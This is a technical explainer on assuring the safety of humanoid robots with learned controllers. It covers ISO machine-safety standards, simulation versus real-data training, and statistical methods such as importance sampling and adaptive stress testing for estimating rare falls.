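# Safety assurance for humanoid robots with learned control: evidence from simulation and from real-world data

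## What must be shown before a learned robot controller counts as safe?

Humanoid robots are shaped roughly like people, with a head, two arms and usually two legs. Manufacturers build them to work in places laid out for people, such as warehouses, hospitals and eventually homes. About 2,500 shipped in 2024. For 2026, *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) cites a projection of around 82,000, and *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026) gives one of more than 50,000.

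Engineers used to write the control software for humanoid robots by hand. Increasingly, they instead train a policy, which is a function, usually a neural network, that turns the robot's sensor readings and instructions into movements. Some developers train mainly in a physics simulator, some mainly on recordings of real behaviour, and many mix the two. Safety assurance means giving other people good grounds to believe that the robot will not hurt anyone. For industrial machinery, it is an old discipline with settled terms and numerical criteria, but its founders developed it for very different machines.

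### From camera image to motor torque

*Introducing Helix 02*, published by the humanoid maker Figure, describes a control system with three learned layers that run at different speeds. The slowest, System 2, interprets the scene and an instruction such as "Carry the bowls to the counter", and outputs a numerical representation of the goal. System 1 combines that goal with images from the head and palm cameras, touch readings from the fingertips and joint positions, and outputs a target for every joint 200 times a second. System 0 converts those targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second while keeping the robot upright.

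The systems are separate because they run at different speeds. In *Helix*, its announcement of the first version, Figure wrote that models that understand images and language are general but slow, while policies that drive motors are fast but not general. Systems 2 and 1 together make up a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. System 0 is a whole-body controller, the fast layer that keeps a humanoid balanced and carries out the requested movements. Figure's version is a network of 10 million parameters, trained in simulation to reproduce human motion, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. The robot's balance therefore depends on parameters that an engineer can't read line by line, as they could the C++.

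The manufacturer of a safety function must also produce separate evidence that it works. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft from the International Organization for Standardization, defines a safety function as one "whose failure can result in an immediate increase of the risk(s)". A typical example is a protective stop that acts when a person comes too close. The work suffers if the policy fumbles a box, but a broken protective stop immediately makes everyone near the robot less safe, whether or not they know it. A safety function has a defined trigger and a defined reaction. Figure writes that System 0 executes every motion "smoothly, safely, and stably", but normally moving safely does not make a controller a safety function.

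### A humanoid moving boxes

Suppose a humanoid of average build carries boxes from a shelf to a pallet in a warehouse where people walk past. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report for a study group of the engineering association IEEE, puts the average build at 163 cm and 66 kg. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* lists collisions, pinching and falls as the ways such a machine could injure someone.

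The basic vocabulary comes from ISO 12100, *Safety of machinery* (2010). A hazard is a "potential source of harm", and harm means physical injury or damage to health. The robot's moving arm is a hazard, as are a box at head height and the 66 kg body, which can topple. A hazardous situation begins when a person is exposed to a hazard, for instance when a worker steps within reach of the arm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how often people are exposed, how often something dangerous happens, and how well people can get out of the way.

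Safety depends on the conditions in which a robot operates as well as on its policy. The same robot and policy pose little risk in a fenced aisle but considerably more in a shop where children run about. Any safety claim must therefore state its operating conditions, meaning the places, tasks, people and circumstances it covers.

Suppose the manufacturer now adds a protective stop. The relevant standard is ISO 13849-1, *Safety of machinery* (2023), which covers the parts of a control system that carry out safety functions. *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide to that edition from DGUV, the German accident insurers, lists what the specification of a safety function must contain, including the triggering event, the required reaction, the permitted response time and the machine's behaviour when it loses energy. For the box-mover, part of the specification might read, "When a person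 comes within two metres, stop walking and hold still within one second."

Verification checks whether the robot meets this specification. For example, engineers move a dummy across the two-metre line and time the reaction. Validation checks whether meeting the specification protects people in the warehouse. A robot can pass verification and fail validation, because two metres may be too little for someone jogging round a corner, or the sensors may miss a person crouching behind a pallet. ISO 13849-1 has separate clauses for the two, and its validation clause covers the written safety requirements as well as the finished function. Assurance includes the results of both checks and the argument for why a warehouse owner or regulator who did not build the robot should expect those results to hold on later shifts.

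### Predictable behaviour and a safe stopped state

Conventional machine safety assumes that engineers can predict what a machine will do, and that the machine is harmless once it stops. Both assumptions suit a welding arm in a cage. Engineers can list its movements in advance and work out the effect of each possible component failure. When something goes wrong, the control system cuts the power and the brakes hold the arm in place. Hsu (2026) observes in *Physical AI commercialization's safety gap* that existing robot safety frameworks were made for deterministic systems in controlled environments. ISO similarly acknowledges in the introduction to ISO 13849-1 that most of the standard's content is based on stationary factory machines, though the standard does not exclude others.

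A learned policy weakens the first assumption even if its parameters are fixed and it always returns the same output for the same input. A robot in a warehouse never receives quite the same input twice, because the light, the box labels and the people change, and no one can work out from the parameters what the network will do with a new image. Testing every situation is not feasible either. Prather and Keller report that the stability of a humanoid depends so heavily on its control algorithm that a standard set of validation tests would have to be very broad, "at the limits of practicability". A policy that keeps learning after installation adds to the problem, and the 2025 draft from ISO lists unintended "self-evolving behaviour" of artificial intelligence among the causes of malfunction. ISO 13849-1 offers little help because, as DGUV points out, its software section contains no specific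 requirements for software that uses AI.

A stopped humanoid cannot be assumed harmless, because it stays standing only by making constant small corrections. ISO's *Robotics*, a draft standard for such machines, calls this "actively controlled stability". Locking the brakes and cutting the power conventionally puts a fixed arm in a safe state, but Prather and Keller write that a humanoid's locked pose must be assumed unstable. If it loses power, a 66 kg humanoid may fall, possibly while holding a box and possibly onto the person whose approach triggered the stop.

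Lundteigen (2026), in *Machine Safety*, lists among the requirements of the European Machinery Directive that a loss of power must not lead to a hazardous situation and that a machine must have an emergency stop. These requirements are hard to meet for a balancing robot, which can fall when it is stopped or loses power. Bringing it to rest without dropping it is a separate design problem. Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, told a trade conference that the industry did not yet have even the "easy big red button", according to Tech Briefs.

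### Average, rate and worst case

A policy that is 99% reliable may still be unsafe. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot making 10,000 movements a day, with 1% of them wrong, makes 100 mistakes a day. They write that this could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital.

A reliability percentage does not show whether a robot's errors are harmless or dangerous. Two box-moving robots could each make 100 errors a day and have the same reliability score. One only ever sets boxes down crooked. The other usually does the same, but in one error out of 10,000, or about once every 100 days, it swings a box through the space where a worker is standing. A robot that scored 95%, and stood still and waited for help in the other 5% of cases, would have a lower score than either but might well be safer than both.

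It helps to keep apart three claims that people make about such robots:

- **Average performance.** "The robot places 99% of boxes correctly." A modest number of trials can support this, as long as the trials resemble the real work.
- **A low rate of dangerous failures.** "In this warehouse, the robot endangers a person less than once in a million hours." Ordinary trials will probably contain no such event at all, and a clean record proves little. The 2025 draft from ISO warns explicitly against treating few or no accidents as a sign of low risk.
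- **No dangerous failure within stated limits.** "With boxes under 10 kg and a person within reach, the hand never moves faster than 25 cm a second." A single counterexample refutes this. Unless engineers can test every possible case, they need a mathematical proof or a physical mechanism, such as a motor too weak to exceed the limit.

None of these claims implies the others. A robot that always moved its hands slowly could still put half its boxes in the wrong place or fall on someone. The worst-case claim also no longer applies outside the stated limits, for instance when someone loads a 12 kg box. Daniele Pucci, who heads the Italian humanoid company Generative Bionics, made much the same distinction in Robotics & Automation News, between a machine that is "clever on average" and one that is "safe in the worst case".

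### What performance level d measures

Machine-safety engineers already have a scale for the claim about rates. ISO 13849-1 sorts safety functions into five performance levels, a to e, by their average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. Lundteigen gives the ranges, and the last column of the table below converts them into hours.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average hours per dangerous failure |
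|---|---|---|
| a | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| b | 0.000003 to 0.00001 | 100,000 to about 330,000 |
| c | 0.000001 to 0.000003 | about 330,000 to 1 million |
| d | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | 1 million to 10 million |
| e | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 | 10 million to 100 million |

The risk assessment determines which level a function needs. Severe injuries, frequent exposure and little chance of escape all raise the required level. Engineers then calculate the achieved level from the reliability of the components, the share of faults that the system detects by itself, and the chance that a single cause disables two supposedly independent channels. Verification succeeds if the achieved level is at least the required one. Prather and Keller note that ISO 10218 requires level d for the typical highest-risk safety functions of industrial robots.

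One million hours is about 114 years of continuous running for one robot, but ten thousand robots that each work 2,000 hours a year accumulate 20 million hours in a year. Over that time, a level d function would fail dangerously between 2 and 20 times. A "dangerous failure" here means that the protection would not work if someone needed it, so whether anyone gets hurt depends on who is nearby.

Level d's limit of at most one failure in a million hours applies to one complete safety function, from the sensor through the logic to the actuator. ISO 13849-1 covers only the safety-related part of the control system, and most of the policy's errors endanger nobody. It would therefore be wrong to compare the limit with the policy's total of a hundred errors a day, about four an hour if the robot works round the clock, and conclude that the policy needs a four-million-fold improvement.

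Suppose one of the box-mover's hundred daily errors sends an arm towards a worker. The protective stop then has to act about once a day, and the worker's safety depends much more on how often the stop fails than on how often the policy errs. The policy can stay at 99% as long as the stop catches that kind of error, though the stop might miss others, such as a box falling on someone's foot. The policy must also be unable to interfere with the stop. Lundteigen explains that when a safety function shares a control system with ordinary functions, the manufacturer has to demonstrate that the ordinary ones cannot block or delay it.

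The stop must also not hurt anyone, which is hard for a humanoid because it has to keep balancing to stop without falling. This makes the whole-body controller part of the safety function, and Prather and Keller also conclude that balance-related actions belong to the safety system. However, the hourly failure rates behind performance levels suit components that break at random, whereas a balance controller can fail because of a shove, a loose strap on the floor or an unexpectedly heavy box while every component works as designed. The study group prefers to measure how often a recovery succeeds under given conditions. It points to autonomous driving, where engineers already analyse functions that can be inadequate even when nothing malfunctions. In September 2025, it found no test methods for validating a balance safety function. If the whole-body controller is learned, a manufacturer may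 therefore still have to show that a neural network has a very low rate of dangerous failures, which ISO 13849-1 does not explain how to do.

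## How do simulation-first and data-driven development differ?

In simulation-first development, developers train and test a policy mainly in a simulator before running it on a real robot. In data-driven development, they train it mainly on recordings of people or remote-controlled robots. For example, Figure trained the balance layer of Helix 02 in a simulator, but for the layers above it, the company now pays people around the world to film themselves doing chores. Developers using either approach can test the policy in a simulator or on recordings, but the choice affects what they record as they work, and so what an assessor can later inspect.

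### Training in a simulator

Simulation-first development starts with a digital copy of the robot. Engineers enter the shape and mass of every part, the limits of every joint, the behaviour of the motors and the position of the sensors. In Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's open-source framework for robot learning, they also set the friction and mass of other objects in the scene, according to the company's technical report *Isaac Lab* (2025). A physics engine then calculates, in tiny time steps, how everything moves and collides.

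Next, the engineers write a reward, a formula that scores what the robot does. For walking, it might add points for keeping to the requested speed and deduct points for falling, jerking or wasting energy. At first the policy produces more or less random movements. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to raise the score, so nobody has to show the robot where to put its feet.

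This takes a great deal of practice, so Isaac Lab runs thousands of copies of the scene at once on graphics processors. Its predecessor used the same method to cut training times for complex tasks from days to hours. If 4,000 simulated robots move at the speed of real ones, they accumulate five and a half months of practice in an hour, and their falls damage no hardware.

The simulated physics is never quite right, though. The difference between how a robot behaves in a simulator and how it behaves in reality is the sim-to-real gap, which the RAI Institute, a robotics research organisation, traces to simplified objects and imperfect models of contact. The usual remedy is domain randomisation. Instead of giving every floor a friction coefficient of 0.7, engineers specify a range, say 0.4 to 1.0, and each simulated robot gets a different floor. They vary the weight of the box, the strength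 of the motors and the delay of the sensors in the same way, and add random shoves. A policy that copes with all this has a better chance in a real warehouse, which with luck is just one more variation. Training then looks for the parameters θ that maximise

J(θ) = E_ξ [ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here ξ is one draw of friction, weight and the other randomised quantities, r is the reward for taking action a in state s at step t, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over all draws and chance events within each run. Because the score is an average, a policy can score very well and still fall in rare conditions. For example, a policy might fall only when friction, box weight and sensor delay are all in the worst tenth of their ranges. If the three vary independently, that happens in one draw out of 1,000 and barely affects the average.

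Finally, engineers copy the network to a real robot. Agility Robotics uses this method for its warehouse humanoid Digit, according to NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* (2026). If the real robot stumbles where the simulated ones did not, engineers can correct the robot model or widen the ranges, and train again.

### Training on recordings

The classic way to make recordings is teleoperation, in which a person moves the robot by remote control. A computer stores the camera images and the robot's state at each moment, together with the movements that followed. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) explains that this method is appealing because the robot itself produces the data, which therefore closely fits its abilities. But every hour of data requires a robot and an operator, who often cannot feel what the robot is touching. According to Potter,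 only a fraction of the recordings turn out to be useful.

People can carry hand-held grippers to wherever the work is and collect data without a robot. Recording video with a head-mounted camera takes even less equipment, but developers have to convert the video into robot data. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues used software to reconstruct the camera's path and the positions of the wearer's hands, then converted these into matching movements for a robot's hands. They found it hard to estimate how far open a hand was while it held something, so they left gripping out of the converted data and relied on robot recordings for it.

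The policy learns from this material by imitation. In the standard method, behaviour cloning, the network receives the camera images o and the instruction l at time t and predicts the next H actions in the recording. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ so that the actions predicted by the policy π_θ(aₜ…aₜ₊ₕ | oₜ, lₜ) come close to what the person did. This method needs no reward function, so nobody has to define what counts as, for example, a well-folded shirt.

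Developers of vision-language-action models build on existing models. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, told the podcaster Patel that the company's model adds an action module to an existing vision-language model, which links images with text. Given the instruction "clean up the kitchen", the combined model can first generate intermediate steps in words, such as picking up the dish and then the sponge. The action module turns each step into continuous movement.

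A well-known weakness of imitation is that errors compound. The recordings mostly show people doing the job well. If the robot reaches a little too far to the left, its next camera image differs slightly from any in the recordings, so its next action is likely to be worse, and the one after that worse still. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε at each step in familiar situations and never recovers from its first error. By step t, the probability that it has erred is at most εt, so the expected number of bad steps over a task of T steps can reach roughly εT²/2. A policy that recovered immediately would make only εT. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is about 5 bad steps without recovery and 0.1 with it. Doubling the task length roughly quadruples the first figure but only doubles the second. Low error on recordings kept back for testing is therefore weak evidence of how the robot will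 perform, because its own actions determine what its cameras show next.

Developers counter this by having an operator take over when the robot drifts and steer it back. The correction then goes into the training data as an example of recovery. Reinforcement learning on the robot goes further by letting it learn from its own attempts. In the 2026 talk *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data*, Levine noted that most robot learning still relies on demonstrations and discussed ways for robots to improve from their own experience. Levine had earlier told Patel that imitation comes first because learning from experience takes far too long unless the model already has some idea of the job.

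### Why robots walk from simulation and grip from recordings

Walking is well suited to simulation because much of the physics is that of the robot's own body, which the manufacturer knows from its design files, and the feet usually touch a hard floor. Speed and uprightness are also easy to score. Good examples of walking are hard to record, because no remote operator can adjust a robot's ankles hundreds of times a second.

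In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, Goldberg (2025) writes that simulation works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but is "notoriously unreliable" for manipulation. A grip depends on shifting contacts between edges and surfaces, tiny deformations, and friction that varies with microscopic roughness. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Every new object brings new unknowns, but a person can demonstrate how to pick up almost anything.

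The box-moving robot must walk and handle objects. Until recently, its maker would have trained the legs in a simulator and the hands on recordings, but developers increasingly use simulation for hand skills too. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes researchers using simulation to teach robots to align gears, connect cables and assemble small parts. Isaac Lab 3.0, which NVIDIA presented in November 2026, works more closely with Newton, a physics engine that can model cloth, cables and many-jointed hands. On a benchmark of camera-guided handling, it processed training data up to 2.5 times as fast as version 2.3 with the older engine.

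World Labs, which builds AI models of three-dimensional scenes, records a real task and rebuilds it as an interactive simulation. The recording includes the robot, its sensors, the objects and some demonstrations. The company then varies conditions such as the clutter, physics and camera angle. Its *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) reports that policies learned complex handling tasks in these simulations with no real training data, then ran reliably for hours on physical robots. This is strong evidence against the view that handling cannot be learned in simulation. However, the simulations were themselves built from measurements and demonstrations of the real task, so the method still uses real data at an earlier stage than policy training.

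### How the 2026 systems mix the two

NVIDIA's GR00T 2, also from November 2026, is a robot model built largely on human video. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology outlet Huxiu, reports that the model's initial training data included about 403,000 hours of first-person human video, 10,000 hours of work with hand-held grippers and 23,500 hours of teleoperation. Only the teleoperation data, about one hour in twenty, comes from a robot.

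Most of that video has no motor commands attached, but GR00T 2 can learn from it because the system is a world action model, which predicts upcoming camera images as well as the robot's actions. *Ego4WAM* (2026) describes a similar model with two connected branches, one for video and one for actions. Recordings that include actions train both branches, while video alone trains only the video branch. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) trained a model only on first-person human recordings, 50,000 hours of them, in its first stage of training. The model succeeded more often on real robots than a version without that stage, especially in surroundings that looked unfamiliar.

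易 reports that adding human video raised GR00T 2's progress score on 72 real-robot tasks from 50% to 70%. NVIDIA also tried the model on 50 tasks that the robot had never performed. The average success rate was 40% without any demonstration, 71% after one demonstration per task and 95% after five. Docca's announcement omits the 40% average and reports that the model completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once. Both figures can be true because a robot can complete a task once and still fail at it most of the time, so the average is the better guide to how often the robot fails.

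The company MicroAGI then trains GR00T 2 further in simulation, using reinforcement learning in Isaac Lab 3.0, so that a robot arm can swap Ethernet cables. Software agents help build and calibrate the simulated scenes.

Other developers combine simulation and real-world data from the start. *HuGe* (2026), a vision-language-action model for humanoids, learns from human video and simulated robot demonstrations together, both translated into a common code for whole-body motion. *Real2Render2Real* (2025) turns a scan of an object and a single human video into many robot demonstrations by rendering images, without simulating how the object would move under force. Figure's balance layer also combines the two, since it learned in simulation to reproduce human motion. When a robot is described as "trained in simulation", an assessor would do well to ask which layer was trained that way and at which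 stage.

### The dispute over training data

Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks general-purpose robots will come, but not soon. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the training data of a large vision-language model. As of August 2025, the largest reported teleoperation dataset contained about one year of data. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software cannot reliably recover exact finger movements from two-dimensional images. Goldberg favors deploying useful robots early, by combining learned models with conventional engineering, and collecting data as they work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages.

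If human video counts, the gap has since narrowed a good deal. Through an app, Figure's Index programme collects videos that people record of their own housework or jobs. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, 30 minutes of video arrive every second, or 4.9 years a day. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of video would take about 56 years, and the hundredfold growth Figure is aiming for would cut this to about seven months. These raw uploads contain no motor commands. Goldberg's point about imprecise movements also applies to them, although GR00T 2's gains suggest that imprecise data is worth more than he allowed. The target of 100,000 years may also be wrong. Levine told Patel that nobody knows how much data robots need, and that it is more useful to ask how much they need before they can start collecting it through real work.

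Levine is sceptical of substitutes for real data for a different reason. A trainee pilot in a flight simulator focuses on what will help them fly a real aeroplane, but a model trained on simulated and real data has no such aim and learns each as a separate task. Levine also argued that experience a system generates for itself cannot add knowledge about the world, because that knowledge has to come from outside the system. He concluded that a model needs a strong foundation of real data before it can make good use of anything else.

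Kareer and colleagues, including Levine, provide some evidence for this. They took models trained on robot data with different degrees of variety and trained them further on a few hours of human video for each new task. The video helped only when the earlier robot data was varied enough. In that case, success at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar kitchen rose from 32% to 71%, and accuracy at sorting eggs by colour rose from 57% to 78%. The experiment did not involve simulation, so it supports Levine's argument about simulation only by analogy.

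Few people on the simulation side want to do without real data. Harry Mellsop, co-founder of the simulation company Antioch, calls it the gold standard in Koetsier (2026), *Here’s A $32 Million Bet That Robots Don’t Need A Billion Dollars*. But he objects that most companies cannot afford Figure's approach, which will cost over $1 billion in data and computing within a year. They could instead do most of the training in simulation and use a little real data to correct the simulator. NVIDIA's *R²D²* reports that synthetic data let the company develop an earlier model, GR00T N1.5, in 36 hours instead of collecting data by hand for months. The synthetic data came from a world model, a neural network trained on recordings to predict what happens after an action. Levine could fairly count this result as support for his side too, because the network learned from recordings.

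For safety, the ability to recreate dangerous situations is a stronger argument for simulation than cost. *Isaac Lab* points out that real recordings lean towards normal conditions, while high-speed collisions, broken hardware and unpredictable crowds are dangerous or difficult to reproduce. No company will let a 66 kg robot fall towards a worker 10,000 times to collect examples, but it can simulate those falls, as long as it can also show that they resemble real ones.

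A reader commenting on an essay by Levine observed that every substitute for real robot data keeps some of reality's constraints and loses others. A simulator may get the robot's geometry right but miss unusual friction, while human video shows the purpose of a movement but not the body that has to carry it out. Considering what each source leaves out seems a better guide than either side's slogan. For handling unfamiliar objects, the evidence so far mostly favours large amounts of real recordings, though World Labs' results are a notable exception. The case for simulation is stronger for balance and for accidents that nobody can stage. Most of the people quoted here have a company that sells what they recommend.

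### What an assessor can inspect

Anyone judging the box-mover's safety would want to know what its training covered, and the two development approaches provide quite different evidence about that.

| Question | Simulation-first | Data-driven |
|---|---|---|
| Did training include a 12 kg box? | The settings give the range of weights | Someone has to find out, as weight is hard to judge from video |
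| Did people walk in front of the robot? | The scene files show whether there were people and how they moved | Someone has to search the recordings or rely on their labels |
| What counted as good behaviour? | The reward formula | What the demonstrators did and the developer kept |
| Can an outsider repeat the training? | Yes, with the same files and software, though the network may come out slightly different | Only with access to the dataset |
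| What is likely to be missing? | Whatever the engineers did not think of | Whatever people seldom do or film |

The simulation records are shorter and more precise. If they list box weights from 1 to 10 kg, an assessor can immediately see that a 12 kg box is outside the range. Reconstructed scenes like World Labs' are harder to check because a generative model, with its own training data, supplied part of the geometry and physics.

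A dataset needs a record of who collected what, where and with which equipment, and of what the developer discarded. Figure discloses a fair amount of this for Index. Software filters the uploads for quality, and staff check samples for fraud. The company then discards segments that are too similar to earlier ones, rebalances the rest and adds captions. Each 1,000 hours contains 373 different tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 places. Those figures show variety, but an assessor would also want to know how many clips show someone stepping into the path of a moving arm, and whether a quality filter removed such clips. Rebalancing also changes how often each kind of event appears, so nobody can tell from the finished dataset how often near misses happen in the real world.

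Other companies may also hold part of the training history. Physical Intelligence builds on Google's Gemma, which had extensive training before it controlled a robot. NVIDIA has published 100,000 hours of the human video used to train GR00T 2, about a quarter of the total.

Even complete records would not amount to a specification of the trained network. The reward looks most like one, but it can only discourage contact with people, not forbid it. Suppose the box-mover earns 1 point for each box and loses 50 for touching a person. If hurrying moves two more boxes an hour and causes one extra contact every 100 hours, it gains 200 points and loses 50 over that time, so training will favour hurrying. The assessor can find the 50-point penalty in the file and object to it. With demonstrations, the same haste could come from warehouse workers who habitually reached past one another, and it would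 not appear as a number anywhere.

Networks also do things their developers never planned. Levine told Patel about a laundry-folding robot that picked up two T-shirts by accident, began to fold one, and threw the other back into the bin when it got in the way. The developers were pleased, but they discovered this behavior by watching the robot, and they would have discovered an unwelcome one the same way.

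Goldberg's preferred engineering approach helps with safety assurance because it divides a robot's software into modules that engineers can test, repair and replace one at a time. Many of those modules follow algorithms that people can fully understand. The whole robot can still make errors, and Ambi's machines drop a package a few times an hour. With an end-to-end network, an assessor has to test the policy as a whole, and if the developer then trains it on another week of corrections, the test results are for the previous version.

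## What can tests in simulation show about rare failures?

An assessor has to judge a learned policy by watching what the robot does in many situations. Testing in a simulator costs little, and engineers can repeat the whole test after every round of retraining. Kolhar (2026), a test engineer at Figure, argues in *We know how to build smarter robots* that robots trained by reinforcement learning behave in too many ways for a fixed list of test cases to cover. Kolhar wants developers to run random simulations on a large scale and to search deliberately for failures. Both methods need only the policy's inputs and outputs, so they work no matter how the developer trained the policy.

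### Setting up a test campaign

Suppose the maker of the box-moving robot wants to know how often it falls when someone bumps into it. Engineers first state the operating conditions, such as a level warehouse floor and boxes of up to 10 kg. They then choose the parameters that vary from run to run, such as bump strength, floor friction and sensor delay. Each parameter needs a probability distribution describing how often each value occurs in this warehouse.

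The test also requires a failure criterion that the computer can check by itself. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) counted a four-legged robot's run as failed if the body sank below 15 cm, tilted by more than about 75 degrees or hit something with a force above 80 newtons. A run also failed if the robot got stuck or ran out of time. In each run, the computer draws a value for every parameter, simulates perhaps 30 seconds and records whether the robot failed.

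For domain randomisation in training, engineers may use any ranges that produce a good policy, but a test can only show how often failures occur under the distribution of conditions tested. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) describes a simulation campaign that helped designers decide where a humanoid needs padding. They simulated 400 falls after pushes, 400 after power cuts, 400 after collisions with obstacles and 100 after slips. The results show that damage occurs mainly on the sides of the body. They do not show how often slips cause falls in practice, because the designers chose the number of falls of each type themselves.

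### The cost of plain random sampling

If the robot falls in k of N runs, the natural estimate of its failure probability p is k/N. This is the Monte Carlo method. Its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N), and the estimate lands within one standard error of the true value about two times in three. For small p, the standard error as a fraction of p is roughly

1/√(Np)

If each run has a probability p of ending in a fall, N runs produce Np falls on average, so the precision of an estimate of p depends on how many falls the campaign produces. Estimating p with a relative error of 10% requires about 100 falls. If p is 1 in 100,000, that takes about 10 million runs.

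Published humanoid tests are much smaller. *Learning Reusable Hybrid Motion Priors for Humanoid Locomotion from Motion Imitation* (2026) reports 21 falls in 1,024 simulated runs of 30 seconds, a fall rate of 2.1% with a relative error of about 22%. A robot that falls once in 100,000 runs would have a 99% chance of completing the same number of runs without a fall. A robot that falls ten times as often would still have a 90% chance, so a test with no falls would hardly help distinguish the two.

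Ten million runs of 30 seconds add up to nine and a half years of simulated time. With 4,000 simulated robots running in parallel in real time, that takes about 21 hours, which is practical for a small balance network. A vision-language-action model takes far more computation to test, because the computer has to render camera images and run a large network for every robot. In their simulated tests of such models, He and colleagues ran between 1,000 and 6,000 episodes per policy.

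### Making rare conditions common

Importance sampling needs far fewer runs if engineers have a good idea of what makes the robot fall. They simulate dangerous conditions much more often than they occur in reality, then correct for the oversampling when they estimate the failure rate.

Let x be one complete set of conditions, P(x) its probability in the warehouse, and f(x) a function that equals 1 if the robot falls and 0 if it doesn't. The failure probability is

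p = Σₓ P(x) f(x)

Now choose another distribution Q for the test, and multiply and divide each term by Q(x):

p = Σₓ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · f(x)

This is the average of f(x) times a weight, w(x) = P(x)/Q(x), over conditions drawn from Q. Engineers can therefore draw N sets of conditions from Q, simulate them and calculate

p̂ = (1/N) Σᵢ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ)

A fall in conditions that the test makes 100 times too common counts as one hundredth of a fall. If Q equals P, every weight is 1 and the formula gives the plain count. The estimate is correct on average as long as Q assigns some probability to every condition in which the robot can fall.

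Suppose each run of the box-mover's test contains one bump. A hard bump tips the robot sideways, and it has to step out to catch itself. If its sensors lag, the policy responds to where the body was a moment ago, and the foot lands late. The late foot still holds on a dry floor, but on a wet one it slips and the robot falls. The robot recovers from any one or two of these problems, and falls only when a hard bump, sensor lag and a wet floor occur together.

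| Condition | Share of bumps in the warehouse (P) | Share of test runs (Q) | Weight (P/Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard shove | 2% | 50% | 0.04 |
| Slippery floor | 2% | 50% | 0.04 |
| Sensor delay | 2.5% | 50% | 0.05 |
| All three, if independent | 0.001% | 12.5% | 0.00008 |

Plain sampling produces one fall in 100,000 runs. With Q, one run in eight ends in a fall, and each fall counts as 0.00008 of a fall. Multiplying 1/8 by 0.00008 gives 1 in 100,000, the same rate as plain sampling. Estimating this rate with a relative error of 10% takes about 700 runs with Q, compared with 10 million with plain sampling.

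### How a poor sampling distribution misleads

The example is unusually favorable because the engineers already knew which three conditions mattered. Suppose they thought sensor delays were harmless and included a delay in only 1 run in 1,000. A campaign of 700 runs would then have an 84% chance of producing no falls, which would give an estimate of zero. If one fall did occur, its weight would be 0.04 and the estimate would be 1 in 17,500, nearly six times too high. The estimates would still average to the correct rate over endless campaigns, but a manufacturer normally runs only one campaign.

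Tests that cover one kind of fall well can also miss another. For example, the robot might also fall once in 100,000 ordinary bumps, with no hard shove, wet floor or delay, because a box catches its knee. Under the distribution in the table, only about 88 of the 700 runs have ordinary conditions, so the campaign will almost certainly miss this kind of fall. The engineers would report about 1 in 100,000 with an error of 10%, when the true figure is nearly twice as high. The calculated error would not account for the missed falls, because it is based only on falls that occurred in the runs.

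Very uneven weights are one warning sign. Statisticians often summarise them as an effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is roughly the number of equally weighted runs that would give the same precision. In 50 real trials of a robot arm putting a banana on a plate, He and colleagues had an effective sample size of about 12. Their 95% interval for the original policy's failure rate ran from 6% to 17%. Weights become more uneven in long runs if the test changes the disturbances at every step, because the weights of the steps multiply.

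Two honest testers can also get different results from the same test. In *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing*, Capito, Castillo and Weng (2024) repeated a published importance-sampling test of a self-driving system 100 times and got 100 different risk estimates. They then ran 35 test campaigns on each of two controllers for Rabbit, a simulated two-legged robot, pushing the robot in each campaign. In 35 of the 1,225 possible pairings of one campaign from each controller, the riskier controller appeared safer.

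Their remedy is to fix the number of runs in advance and round the estimate to a preset grid. All 35 campaigns for each controller then agreed, but agreement was easy because the grid steps were about 29 percentage points wide. *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query* (Weng, Capito and colleagues, 2025) later achieved much finer accuracy on the driving test. Even its longest campaign took about one-eightieth as many runs as the original method's average, and 95 of 100 pairs of campaigns agreed.

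### Searching for a fall

Falsification searches for any conditions under which the robot breaks a stated requirement, without estimating how often they occur. One such case is enough to refute a claim that the robot meets the requirement even in the worst case.

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, demonstrates it on a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions. A reinforcement learning algorithm controls the disturbances while the system under test does its normal job. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019), the task is to

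maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) subject to sₜ ∈ E

where s is the state of the simulation, a is the disturbance at each step and E is the set of failures. The algorithm needs a simulator that it can reset, advance by one step and check for failure. For the box-mover, it might first discover that an enormous shove topples the robot, then that a smaller shove, a wet floor and a delay do the same with a much higher probability.

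Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, trained a neural network to topple the four-legged robot ANYmal. They began with a simple walking controller. Four standard tests with random pushes caused no fall in 1,000 trials. The trained network made the robot fall every time, using pushes within the same limits. The researchers also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot by joystick, and three succeeded.

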